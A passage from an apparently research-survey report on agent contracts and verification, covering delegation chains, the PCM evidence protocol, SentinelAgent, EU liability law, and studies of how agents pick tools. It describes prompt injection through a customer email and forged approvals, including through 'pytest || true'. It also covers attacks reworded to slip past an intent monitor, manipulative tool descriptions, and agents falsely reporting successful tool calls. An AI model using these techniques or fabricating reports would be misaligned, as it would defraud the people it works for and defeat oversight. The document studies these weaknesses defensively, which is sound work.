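Building contracts from shared modules works well for the technical part of the work. Payments, bookings and document access recur in many contracts, and experts can examine a popular module far more carefully than a family could examine a whole contract. But combining modules does not show that the clauses protect what the parties care about. For example, a contract could use flawless payment and booking modules and still pay for hotels before the visa arrives.

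Ciliberto and colleagues propose "formalizer" agents for that problem. These agents would draft clauses from a plain description, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that the contract allows but the parties would not want. A formalizer might show the family a refused visa next to three paid hotel rooms and ask whether that is acceptable. The family could then add a clause that allows only refundable bookings until the consulate has decided. Nobody has tested how many such gaps a formalizer would find, or whether a family would read its warnings.

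## Chains of delegation and who answers for a failure

The theorems about proof-carrying contracts cover one agent, but an agent given a task often delegates part of it to another. Suppose Alice, a manager at an online shop, allows a support agent to refund up to $200 on order 81. The support agent tells a returns agent to refund the customer but leaves out the limit. The returns agent reads the customer's email, which contains hidden instructions, and asks the payment agent for $500, saying that Alice approved the amount. The payment agent pays because the request is well-formed and comes from an agent it knows.

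The authority widened when the support agent left out the limit, and the returns agent then invented an approval. Neither step required a stolen password. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that common protocols for messages between agents, such as Google's A2A, can establish who sent a message but not whether to trust the sender. A dishonest agent with a signing key can sign a false message. Falsehoods can also start without any intent to deceive, because language models sometimes report successful tool calls that never happened. Each agent that accepts the claim may then pass it on without saying whether anyone checked it.

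### Promises that rest on other promises

Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to combine proofs about separate components. Each component has a theorem of the form "if A holds, then G holds", where A is what the component needs from others and G is what it promises them. The shop could put three conventional programs around its agents, with these theorems:

| Link | Assumes | Promises |
|---|---|---|
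| Approval service | Only Alice can use Alice's login | Every approval it records came from Alice |
| Gate for the returns agent | Every recorded approval came from Alice | It forwards a refund only if Alice approved at least that amount for that order |
| Payment tool | Alice approved at least the amount in each request | No refund exceeds what Alice approved for it |

If only Alice can use her login, the approval service's records are true. That is what the gate assumes, so Alice has approved every amount the gate forwards. That in turn is what the payment tool assumes, so no refund is too large. In general:

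`if A₁ holds, and each Gᵢ implies Aᵢ₊₁, then the last G holds`

The payment tool's developer can prove the tool's theorem before anyone has written the gate. But somebody has to check that what each program guarantees implies what the next one assumes. Suppose the gate is proved to forward a refund request only if Alice approved some refund for that order. Alice approves $5, the returns agent asks for $50, and the gate forwards the request. The payment tool sends $50. Both programs did what their developers proved, but the gate's guarantee that Alice approved a refund does not imply the payment tool's assumption that she approved $50.

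It is easy to accept an approval without checking that it covers the request. An early version of Ghosh's protocol confirmed that a person had approved something but left the receiver to compare the approval with the request. In a first round of tests, six false claims got through with approvals for smaller or different requests, including a $5 approval presented with a request for $50. The revised protocol makes the comparison itself. One approval for $50 could still support two identical requests, so Ghosh recommends giving each request a unique number when the approval is meant for one use.

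Guarantees can also become incompatible over time. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a register that pairs each booking confirmation with its payment. If an entry means that the hotel is still holding the room, a cancellation makes the entry false even though nobody has changed the register. A booking tool with a valid proof could therefore break the guarantee of a register added later.

Other components may be active while one waits. For example, a merchant may charge an earlier payment while the agent is making a booking. Each reusable module that Ciliberto and colleagues propose therefore includes a description of everything that may change while the module is idle. Some properties also need an argument about the whole system. Two payment providers with proven caps of 2,000 EUR each can together spend 4,000 EUR, so a family with a single budget needs caps that total no more than that budget.

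Chains can also form loops. Suppose two agents share an account, and each promises to stay within its half provided the other does. If both overspend, neither has broken its promise, because each agent's assumption was false. The remedy is to make each promise cover one more step than its assumption. Each agent promises that its next payment will keep it within its half if the other has stayed within its half so far. Then neither can be the first to overspend, so neither ever does. This works for safety properties but not for liveness. If a seller promises to ship once the buyer has paid, and the buyer promises to pay once the goods have shipped, both can keep their promises by waiting forever.

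### Finding the party at fault

Contracts of this kind also give a rule for assigning blame. A component is at fault if its assumption held and its promise failed. If a refund exceeds what Alice approved, an investigator can start with the payment tool. If the tool sent more than the requested amount, it is at fault. If it sent the requested amount, its assumption must have been false, and the investigator checks the gate next. If the gate correctly matched the request to a recorded approval, the fault may lie with the approval service or, failing that, with whoever was responsible for protecting Alice's login.

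When a $50 refund goes out because the gate's specification didn't require it to check amounts, no component is at fault under the rule. Whoever connected the gate to the payment tool made the mistake. In an open market where agents pick their own delegates, it may be unclear who that was.

A type is a simple promise about a value, for example that it is a whole number. Many programs combine code with precise types and code with loose types or none, and the language checks values as they cross between the two. If a check fails, the language assigns blame either to the code that supplied the value or to the code that received it. In 2009 Philip Wadler and Robert Findler proved that the blame always falls on the less precisely typed side, a result often summarised as "well-typed programs can't be blamed".

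The theorem would settle disputes between agents about malformed requests. If an untyped script written by a language model sends the text "fifty" to a payment tool that requires a whole number of cents, the script is at fault. But the theorem covers only type errors. A request for 5,000 cents has the right type whether Alice approved $50 or $5, and a well-typed tool can still pay the wrong person. The theorem also takes the types as given, so a developer who chose an overly permissive type escapes blame.

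Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt (2010), in *Accountability*, start from the evidence left after a failure. Their definition uses a judge, which can be a program, that examines the evidence and states verdicts such as "the returns agent misbehaved" or "either the returns agent or the network operator misbehaved". A protocol provides accountability if the judge meets two conditions, except with negligible probability:

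- Fairness: the judge never blames a party that followed the protocol.
- Completeness: whenever the protocol's goal fails, the judge states a verdict at least as precise as the protocol specifies.

Kuesters and colleagues prove that verifiability is a restricted form of accountability. *Automated Analysis of Accountability* explains that verifiability only requires that someone can detect a failure, while accountability also requires identifying the parties whose misbehaviour caused it. Kuesters and colleagues applied their definitions to contract-signing, voting and auction protocols, found one unusable in practice and proposed a repair.

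Designers can use the definition before any dispute begins to check whether the records they plan to keep would support a verdict. Suppose the returns agent reports that it cancelled a refund, but the payment agent reports that no cancellation arrived. If the judge has only the two agents' own logs, it can fairly conclude only that one of them or the network failed. A relay that signs a receipt for each message would allow a more precise verdict.

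However, the judge needs a protocol that states what each party must do. A travel agent that chooses a dull hotel has not misbehaved under this definition if the hotel satisfies every clause. The definition also does not cover what the guilty party owes or whether it can pay.

### Evidence of what happened on a given day

A theorem about the payment tool covers every possible request, so it holds whichever requests are actually made. It therefore cannot show whether Alice approved a refund on Tuesday, or for how much. To find that out, the payment agent needs a record of what she approved.

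In Ghosh's protocol, called Proof-Carrying Messages or PCM, the sender can back up claims with attested records, which are signed log entries that a party other than the sender wrote. Despite the protocol's name, these records are not mathematical proofs, and they are only as reliable as the people and machines that produced them. The protocol works as follows:

1. The agent's tool calls go through a signer, a separate service that holds the keys and keeps a log the agent cannot change. For important calls, a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result to the signer.
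2. The agent attaches the relevant log entries to its message, along with hashes that show that the entries belong to the log. The signer signs the whole message.
3. The receiver checks the signatures, hashes and entries without having to contact anyone, and gives each claim a verdict.

A claim is "proven" if attested records show that the event happened. It is "unproven" if it has no evidence beyond the agent's own report, or if the receiver cannot tell whether the records match the claim. It is "failed" if the claim is malformed, the evidence is invalid, or the records do not support the claim. Separating "unproven" from "failed" protects honest agents that lack evidence. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, the receiver marked all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

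Deciding what a record shows is harder than signing it. The command `pytest || true` runs a set of software tests and then reports success even if they fail, so an agent could attach a genuine record of success to a false claim that the tests passed. PCM treats any such claim as failed. Agents also name their own calls, so an agent could name a file-reading call "refund-81-approved", get Alice to approve reading the file, and then claim that she approved "refund-81-approved". An early draft accepted this claim. The current version requires three linked records, covering Alice's approval, the question she answered and the call the question was about.

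Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages from real tool runs, of which 712 contained lies. For comparison, Ghosh used the specifications of several existing protocols, rather than their software, to model what a receiver could check under each.

| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|
| Plain A2A, with no check of claims | 712 |
| Sender's signature and repeated messages (RFC 9421) | 682 |
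| Receipts showing that records are in a log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed payment mandates (AP2) | 504 |
| The last three checks together | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

PCM rejected 626 lies and marked another 76 as unproven. All 10 that it accepted relied on stale evidence. In five of them, the sender cited a passing test run, although the code had since changed and the same tests had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited a file that it had since overwritten. The cited events had happened, but the sender chooses which records to show, so its evidence can't establish that nothing has happened since.

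A receiver can reduce this problem by refusing old records. Ghosh also proposes a later version in which the sender would have to include every record from its run since the event, adding about one kilobyte per record. Checking a message currently takes about a millisecond.

These figures probably overstate PCM's performance somewhat. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the lies, and revised the protocol after it accepted 23 of 687 lies in a first run. The final version still missed two of the targets Ghosh had set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99% of honest claims with good evidence. It proved 76 of 78 such claims, or 97.4%. It failed to prove two claims to have reached a website that had returned "not found", because PCM's log recorded that response as a failed call.

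### Authority that can only narrow

PCM uses signed permissions called grants to limit the requests an agent may make, because evidence about past events does not determine what an agent may ask for next. Alice might approve a grant for refunds of at most $200 on order 81, valid for one hour. If she also allows delegation, the support agent can obtain a narrower grant for the returns agent.

For every limit in the old grant, the new grant must contain a limit on the same field that is at least as strict. "At most $150, order 81" passes, but "At most $100, any order" fails because it drops the limit on the order, even though the amount is smaller. Every request that satisfies the new grant therefore also satisfies the old one. If every handoff passes this check, the last agent can make only requests that Alice's original grant allows. In the opening example, the returns agent's request for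 $500 would fail regardless of the reason given for it.

No agent holds a signing key. The signer checks each new grant before signing it, and the receiver checks the whole chain again. To imitate a faulty signer, Ghosh used the real key to sign 11 invalid grants, and the receiver's checks caught all of them. PCM has no way to revoke a grant, so Alice's original grant can last at most 24 hours. In the permission format in *Trust Without Trusting*, delegation can also only narrow the permissions, but the format includes an address where the receiver can check whether a permission has been revoked. The paper's example lets a shopping agent place orders but not use the shop's administration pages, and limits it to 20 requests an hour.

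Narrowing restricts each request separately. A grant for refunds of up to $200 would not by itself stop an agent from asking for $120 five times before the hour is up. The shop would still need a payment tool that keeps a running total, like the one with the $100 budget.

### A model check of delegation chains

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) applies the same idea to agents working for United States federal agencies. A central service issues a signed token at every handoff. Each token can permit only actions that the previous token permitted, and it can add policies that the agent must obey but not remove any. Each token also contains a hash of the previous one, so an investigator can trace any action back to the person whose request started the chain.

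In one example, a citizen applies for disability benefits. An intake agent has permission to read records and check eligibility. It delegates work to a records agent and passes on only the permission to read records. When the records agent tries to send data to an outside address, the service blocks the call. The records agent then makes a permitted query but produces a demographic profile, which the service also blocks because profiles are not on the list of permitted outputs.

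Patil modeled the design in TLA+, a language for describing systems as states and steps, and used a program to check every state the model can reach. In the largest version, which had about 2.7 million states, six properties held in every state, including that authority only narrows, that policies are preserved and that unlisted calls are blocked. This is strong evidence about the design within the limits of the model, but it does not establish that the prototype, about 350 lines of Python, follows the design correctly.

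The model check did not cover a seventh property, intent preservation, which requires each subtask to serve the purpose of the original request. The service judges this with keyword rules and a language model, so the result is probabilistic. When Patil reworded malicious subtasks to sound harmless, the intent check missed 20 of 23. Some descriptions are ambiguous even to a careful reader. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe community support or a sale of personal data to insurers.

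On Patil's own benchmark, the complete system blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 366 legitimate scenarios. But Patil built each category of attack so that at least one of the checks could catch it, and concedes that an attack would succeed if it used a permitted call, produced a permitted type of output and had an innocent description. A delegate that stays within its permissions but serves the wrong purpose is such a case, so the property missing from the model check is important.

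The traceable tokens also give only limited help in assigning blame. If an agency wrongly denies benefits because an agent misread a medical result, the tokens show who authorised each agent but not who misread the result. All the guarantees also depend on the central service. Its prototype signs tokens with a secret key that is also needed to check them, so anyone who can check a token can forge one. An outside judge would therefore have to rely on the service's operator.

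### Who vouches for each assumption

Since every guarantee rests on assumptions, the parties to a contract can agree in advance on who will answer for each one. Ciliberto and colleagues propose organising the assumptions as a tree, with the overall guarantee at the top and the conditions that support it below. For each condition, the parties can supply a proof, name someone responsible, take steps to reduce the risk, or accept it. For the travel contract, the assignments might look like this:

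| Assumption | Who would vouch for it |
|---|---|
| The payment routine records each instruction before sending it | The routine's developer, with a proof |
| No other program can use the payment credentials | The operator of the Airlock |
| No charge exceeds the limit in its instruction | The payment provider |
| The hotel holds a confirmed room until the reservation expires | The hotel |
| The clauses cover everything the family wants to protect | The family and the agency, who may accept that they have missed something |

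If the payment provider changes its rules on who may submit payments, the tree shows which contracts need another review. The parties can also use it to decide how to divide losses. For example, the Airlock could compare its payment records with the provider's statements and refund any overcharge from money set aside for refunds. Deposits or insurance could cover other losses. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a promise to pay for a failure is not evidence that the failure won't happen, and that an automatic refund needs the same analysis as any other tool.

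### How the law treats software and its actions

Contracts between the parties do not bind a stranger who gets hurt. In the European Union, the Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

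A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can escape liability by showing that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. For software, the period over which that knowledge is assessed can continue after the sale, for as long as the manufacturer controls the product through updates.

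Formal verification affects the defence that nobody could have discovered a defect. A manufacturer with a proof can show that a whole class of errors was absent, apart from faults in the trusted base. But a manufacturer that never attempted a proof will struggle to use this defence if a competitor could have found the defect by attempting one, and more so as proofs become easier to produce. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep good records, because courts can order them to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if they refuse.

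The directive would not help the shop recover its $500. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial losses, and it gives companies no claim. A dispute over the refund would fall mainly under contract law.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template for national legislation and has no force until a country enacts it. Under the model law, the parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out. That person cannot disown the action just because the outcome was unexpected.

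The model law also bars the other party from relying on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. Under this rule, a customer who hid instructions in an email to obtain a $500 refund could hardly keep the money, while an honest customer who received a plausible offer from the shop's agent probably could hold the shop to it. These rules determine whom an agent's action binds, but not whether the shop can recover its loss from the supplier of the returns agent, the gate or the payment tool.

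### Whether a proof shifts liability to the specification's author

Suppose the shop asks a contractor for a gate that forwards refunds only for orders with an approval, and the contractor delivers one with a valid proof. The $50 refund then goes out on a $5 approval. The contractor can show that the code does exactly what the shop asked for, so the obvious source of the error is the shop's specification.

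There are good reasons to make the shop bear this loss. It knew what it wanted from approvals, and the contractor may have had no way to find out how the payment tool would use the gate's output. Holding authors responsible for their specifications also gives them a reason to write better ones. Similarly, EU law already exempts the maker of a component from liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer.

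The case against shifting liability is strongest when someone outside the agreement is hurt. The directive's test is whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and a product can match its specification and still fail that test. An injured person can claim against the manufacturer without finding out who wrote the specification, and no contract can exclude that right. Otherwise, a supplier could prove a trivial property of its product and use the proof to disclaim liability for everything else.

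Even between businesses, the division between the coder and the specification's author is often unclear. The same company may write both the code and the specification, so there is nobody to shift the liability to. If the contractor wrote the formal specification from the shop's plain description, the contractor may have introduced the error in translation. A contractor who noticed that the gate ignored amounts should arguably have warned the shop, whatever the specification said. If the failure came from a bug in the compiler or the proof checker, the specification's author did nothing wrong.

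A proof is therefore more likely to change how companies divide a loss among themselves than whether a victim gets compensation. Making the author of the formal statement responsible seems fair between two companies that both understand it. It seems much less fair when a family has approved clauses that a formalizer agent drafted, because the family would bear the loss for text it could not read.

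## Experiments on how agents choose among tools

A component's proof can prevent a loss only if the agent picks that component. No published experiment appears to have tested how a checkable proof or a formal-verification label in a tool's listing affects whether current agents choose it. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments that varied other information in listings, and from records of the software that coding agents install.

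An agent often finds tools in a registry, a public directory where each supplier writes its own tool's name and description. Many of these tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. When the registry is large, a search program first narrows it to a few tools whose descriptions resemble the request. The model then reads those descriptions and calls one tool. A delegator with a lot to lose should be willing to pay extra for a proof, but the model has to choose using only descriptions written by suppliers, who want their own tools to be chosen.

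### Praise and checkable facts

In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave models a request and two tool listings, and required them to call exactly one of the tools. Both listings had the same plain description of what the tool did. Wang then added something to one of them, such as praise or a checkable specification ("Forecast grid resolution 9 km"). The praise was a superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), a claim of popularity, an endorsement from unnamed experts, an endorsement from delighted users, or a "stacked" combination of all four. Wang used neutral filler to even out the lengths and ran every trial with the listings in both orders.

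Wang preregistered the two main studies, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. The studies used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of trials in which the model picked the tool.

| Change | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One superlative | +31 | +39 |
| Stacked praise | +44 | +43 |
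| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |
| First place instead of second, with identical listings | +72 | +72 |

The last row means that when two listings were identical, the first got about 86% of the picks and the second about 14%. The specification did about as well as one superlative, although for mini, Wang made that comparison only after seeing the data. If a proof label works like a specification, the words "formally verified" would attract a good deal of business, but "world-class", which any supplier can write for free, would attract about as much.

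Wang also ran the praise study once on three kinds of task (two of them for mini) that were held back until the analysis was final. Stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect on these tasks, so the preregistered hypotheses about praise failed there, but the test could reliably detect only effects of at least 16 to 26 points. All the preregistered results are provisional until two raters finish checking that the praise contained no factual claims.

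In some trials the praised tool could not do the job. Wang later added another analysis that split these trials by type of limit. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language, however much praise it had. But when the limit was a number, stacked praise raised the rate at which nano picked the inadequate tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's rate from 0% to 21%. Asked to handle a 300-megabyte file, nano picked a tool with a 5-megabyte limit over one with a 2-gigabyte limit in half the trials without praise and in 80% with it. Comparing two theorems is usually harder than comparing two file sizes, so a model as weak as nano could easily prefer a proof of the wrong property.

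The second preregistered study presented limits as separate fields instead of prose. When the weaker tool was praised, fields without sales text raised correct picks by 14 points for nano and 4 for mini across all types of limit. The whole gain came from numeric limits, where correct picks rose from 49% to 88% for nano and from 89% to 100% for mini. Wang's later analysis suggests that the fields helped nano mainly by reducing the effect of the praise, since nano chose correctly 84% of the time from prose without praise. Putting the sales text back next to the fields lowered both models' correct picks on numeric limits by about 13 points.

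An earlier exploratory study tested five models with sales-heavy and neutral tool descriptions. All five favored the sales-heavy descriptions, choosing them in 68% of trials for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and up to about 95% for DeepSeek-V3. These descriptions were longer and contained words about capability, so only the direction of the effect is informative. A "Sponsored" label reduced the preference by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the models. A general warning in the instructions that some tools were commercial partners affected only Claude's choices. Claude tended to pick the second listing, and the other models the first.

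Wang uses the results to explain why suppliers write praise. Suppose two equal tools would split the traffic evenly if neither used praise. For nano, stacked praise multiplied the odds of being picked by about 23, so if only one tool had it, that tool would get 23/24 of the traffic, or 96%, and its rival would get 4%. The rival could return to 50% by adding praise too. Each supplier therefore gains about 46 points of traffic by adding praise, whether or not the other has it. But if both add it, they split the traffic evenly again and have both paid for the copy, which makes this another Prisoner's Dilemma.

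Producing a proof takes far more work than writing a sentence of praise. The argument that good suppliers will offer proofs because silence looks suspicious depends on buyers giving proofs more weight than unsupported claims. A checkable fact influenced these two models no more than a superlative did, so suppliers in a market of such buyers would have little reason to prove anything.

### Edited descriptions and familiar providers

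In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) also found a large effect from combining several edits to a tool's description. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B used the edited tools more than ten times as often as competing tools with the original descriptions. One edit asserted that the tool was the most effective for its purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. When Wang reused this sentence to check the method, it added 49 points for nano and 38 for mini.

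Even without deliberate edits, models have favorites. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASBUSTERS*, collected ten groups of five existing online services that do the same job, such as translation or weather forecasting, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They rotated the order of the list so that every service appeared in each position. Their measure of bias is half the sum of the differences between each service's share of picks and an equal share. If a model picks one of five services 60% of the time and the others 10% each, the measure is

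`½ × (|0.6 − 0.2| + 4 × |0.1 − 0.2|) = 0.4`

which means that 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal. Averaged over bias toward services and bias toward list positions, the seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.38. Most of the models also favored the same services, so a supplier that one model neglects may be neglected by most of the market.

The best predictor of a service's share was how closely its description matched the wording of the request. All the measured features together explained less than 40% of the variation, and promotional wording had little consistent influence. The finding on promotional wording seems to conflict with Wang's results, but Wang's paired listings are better evidence on the effect of praise. Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 existing services that differed in many ways at once, which makes the effect of one kind of wording hard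 to isolate.

Familiarity also affects which tools a model picks. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of details about one service. The model then picked that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. A newly verified tool that hardly appears in training data may therefore lose to an older, unverified one that appears more often.

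They propose having a small model list the tools that can do the job, then choosing one of those at random. Of the tools the model listed, 99.6% were suitable, and it listed 89% of all the suitable tools. Random choice is fair to suppliers, but it would also remove any preference for a verified tool. A delegator that needs a proof would have to allow only tools that have one onto the list.

### Putting a bound on wrong choices

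These experiments report averages for particular sets of tools. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, instead bound how often an agent chooses well when other people keep adding tools to the registry. Each trial works as follows:

1. The program draws a request at random from a benchmark.
2. A language model invents five competing tools, and the program adds them to a pool of 300. In the most damaging tests, the new tools get markers such as "[official]" or "v2", or names nearly identical to that of an existing tool.
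3. The agent searches the pool, reads the top ten descriptions and picks a tool.
4. The language model sees the choice and replaces its five tools with new ones. After ten rounds, the trial counts as a success only if the agent picked a satisfactory tool every time.

After 1,000 trials with *s* successes, the method finds the success probability *p* for which

`P(at most s successes in 1,000 trials) = 0.05`

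If the true probability were any higher than *p*, so few successes would occur less than 5% of the time. *p* is therefore an upper bound on the success rate with 95% confidence. For example, about 180 successes give an upper bound of about 20%, which means the agent fails in at least about 80% of trials.

The four agents, built on open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, chose a satisfactory tool from the original pool 71% to 77% of the time. With misleading markers or near-duplicate names, the bound on their success over ten rounds fell to about 20%. The ten-round rule is strict, but even for a single round with misleading markers, the bound was only 50%. In one case, an agent chose an invented tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" over a working booking tool in nine rounds out of ten. The ten-round bound rose only to 43% when the ten candidates were guaranteed to include a satisfactory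 tool, so the model itself made many of the errors. Yeon and colleagues tried five defenses, and none raised the bound above 50% in the two hardest tests.

The certificate that Yeon and colleagues report is a statistical statement about the agent. It proves nothing about the tools, which were invented and had no working code to verify. The bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, depends on another model's judgment of which tools are satisfactory, and applies only to the kind of competing tools the generator produces, so it does not cover a new trick by a supplier. Because it is an upper bound on success, it can show that an agent is unreliable but not that one is safe.

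### What coding agents install

Coding agents make similar choices when they add libraries, packages of existing code, to a program. For their PinTrace benchmark, described in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 programming tasks from the question site Stack Overflow and recorded which versions of Python libraries the models specified. Each choice can be checked against public databases that list known vulnerabilities by version.

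Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the tasks with specified versions included at least one version with a known vulnerability. Most of these vulnerable versions were rated high or critical in severity. In 72% to 91% of cases, the vulnerability was public before the model's training data ended. The models also converged on the same small set of risky versions. One typical answer used version 41.0.3 of a cryptography library, which installs without warning and has seven known vulnerabilities.

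In PinTrace, instructing models to choose safe library versions made no meaningful difference, but supplying version constraints from an outside source greatly reduced vulnerable choices. This suggests that the models had no way to look up which versions were vulnerable when choosing, and an instruction to prefer verified libraries would probably have the same weakness. However, PinTrace tested models on single prompts, while an agent in a real project can run a vulnerability scanner before it finishes.

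Twist and Zhang (2026), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests that five coding agents had written for real projects. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. At least one library was imported in 29.5% of the requests, but only 1.3% added a library that the project did not already list among its dependencies. When the agents added one, they specified a version 75% of the time. That is good practice, but Twist and Zhang did not measure whether those versions were safe. The most common additions included many testing and development tools.

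The agents in these projects imported 3,988 different outside libraries, a much wider range than earlier studies found for models working without a project. The existing code probably determined many of these choices. Agents starting a new project have more freedom but seem to choose from a narrower range of tools. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Anthropic's coding agent 2,430 open-ended requests in four new projects. Among the responses with a clear choice, it chose Stripe for 91% of payment systems and GitHub Actions for 94% of automated build systems. Ong and Vikati say they cannot tell whether the agent favors such products for their quality or because they appear often in its training data.

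In 12% of the clear choices, the agent wrote its own solution instead of recommending a product. It did so for every login system in the Python project, and a mistake in a login system could let an attacker into users' accounts. A proof gives a verified component no advantage if the agent never considers using a component.

### Evidence from stronger models

Most of the controlled experiments use small models, so some of these weaknesses may disappear in better ones. The results so far are mixed. *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools* (2026) plants tools that look right but have a specific flaw, so that calling one exposes a particular reasoning mistake. According to AI Accelerator Institute's *The canary test AI agents keep failing*, the most susceptible hosted model was in the middle of the capability range, and a provider's cheaper model sometimes did better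 than its more expensive one.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested newer models on a choice between two software packages. The honest package had far more downloads and a more recent release, shown in separate fields. The rival's description contained one false sentence, which said that development of the honest package had stopped and that the rival was its maintained successor. There was no hidden instruction, and the rival's publisher had a genuine account. GPT-5.5 installed the rival in none of 72 cases, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 43. Across thirteen other models, the false sentence worked in about half of all decisions, though some models were almost never fooled and others almost always were.

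Many models in this test gave more weight to one sentence of free text than to the accurate fields, though they could see both. Wang's remedy therefore probably depends on removing the suppliers' text as well as adding fields. Louck and colleagues propose a narrower rule that deletes any sentence making a claim about somebody else's product. This stopped 130 of 131 attacks that had succeeded without it and changed none of 348 honest choices. But the rule would let through a supplier's false claim that its own tool is formally verified.

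Better reasoning about one listing may also not be enough, because a buyer has to work out how the seller will behave. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 agents bought and sold repairs, and only the seller knew whether the buyer needed a cheap repair or an expensive one. The cheap repair cost the seller 2 and the expensive one 6. Under one set of rules, buyers could verify which repair they had received. They should then look for sellers who make the same profit on both repairs, for example by charging 3 and 7, because those sellers gain nothing by supplying the wrong one.

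The buyers looked at the low prices and ignored the profits. In 16-round markets, sellers without instructions to care about others kept cheating, and verification worked no better than having no rules. In single-round markets, a rule that made sellers liable for solving the buyer's problem worked because it protected buyers who had not thought about the seller's incentives. The experiment used one model in a simulated market, but it suggests that checkable evidence may give little help to agents that must draw the right conclusion from it, and that a rule that blocks the bad outcome is safer.

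### From a label to a check

A supplier can write "formally verified" in a tool's description without proving it. *ProbeID* (2026) notes that the MCP specification treats a tool's statements about itself as untrusted, and that a copied description gets the same search score as the original. A counterfeit of a verified payment tool would therefore appear next to the real one in search results, with the same claim of verification.

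Adding a signature does not help much. The dishonest package succeeded in 69 of 72 cases when Louck and colleagues attached a valid signature, and in all 72 without one. In half of the replies, the model cited the signature as a reason to believe the false sentence, although the signature showed only who had published the package.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) reports a similar problem with messages between agents. In one experiment, evidence that a sender was authenticated and had delegated authority made two models 33 to 42 points more likely to act on false claims, and increased their likelihood of acting on true claims by about as much. In another, a cue about a message's origin made one model act less often on both true and false claims. Neither cue helped the models tell true claims from false ones. Reliability labels can sometimes help, but they have to come from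 someone who has checked the information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026), such labels on web search results somewhat reduced agents' use of wrong information.

Doshi and colleagues propose that MCP require every tool to declare whether its outputs are verified or untrusted. For an open market, they suggest certifying the labels independently, and perhaps eventually checking some of them against the tool's code. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry that keeps tamper-resistant receipts of verification and shows each tool's status to agents. The value of that status depends on who ran the check.

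| Evidence that comes with the tool | What a dishonest supplier can still do | Whom the agent relies on |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's statement that it is verified | Make the statement about any tool | The supplier |
| The same statement with a signature | Sign a false statement | The supplier |
| The result of a proof check by the registry | Prove a trivial property | The registry and its checker |
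| A proof that the agent's own software checks | Prove a trivial property | The agent's own checker |

A registry that runs the checker can reject invalid proofs once for all its users. It should record the exact theorem and the hash of the code, so that a supplier cannot reuse the result for a different tool. An agent that runs the checker itself does not have to rely on the registry. *FM Meets AI* presents add-ons that let agents run more than 60 existing verification programs in isolated containers. An agent can also try to write a missing proof. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) describes an agent that proved 44% of a set of statements about programs.

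Either way, a conventional program should act on the result before the model sees the list of tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) describes a host program that checks a tool server's signature and a list of permitted tools before the first call. A similar program could require a valid proof of a property chosen by the delegator, such as the $100 spending limit, and remove every payment tool that lacks one. Praise and list order could still influence the model's choice, but only among tools that satisfy the limit. The drawback is that the program may remove every tool when few suppliers offer proofs.

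Nobody seems to have compared such a filter with a model that only reads the labels. A direct experiment could offer an agent three similar payment tools: one with a valid proof of the spending limit, one with a valid proof of something trivial, and one with only the words "formally verified". Varying the prices and the amount at stake would show how much the agent will pay for a proof. Providing a proof checker would show whether the agent uses it.

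## Experiments on how agents rely on each other's work

After choosing a tool or another agent, a delegator has to decide how much of its work to check. Checking all of it can take as much effort as doing the work, but skipping the checks lets errors through. The main experiments on this question gave agents track records, labels, test results or a chance to check the work, but not formal proofs. They therefore show how agents handle the evidence that a proof would replace or accompany.

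### Paying to check a teammate

*Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured trust by how much agents pay to check each other. In Chen's game, four agents escape from a room if one of them gives a four-part password. Each agent can solve the puzzle for one part. For the other parts, it sees which agents have endorsed an answer, but not the answer itself. In each round an agent can pass, pay one of its four coins to see and solve another agent's puzzle, or volunteer a password. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game kills one agent at random. The score of each agent that escapes is the number of coins it has left.

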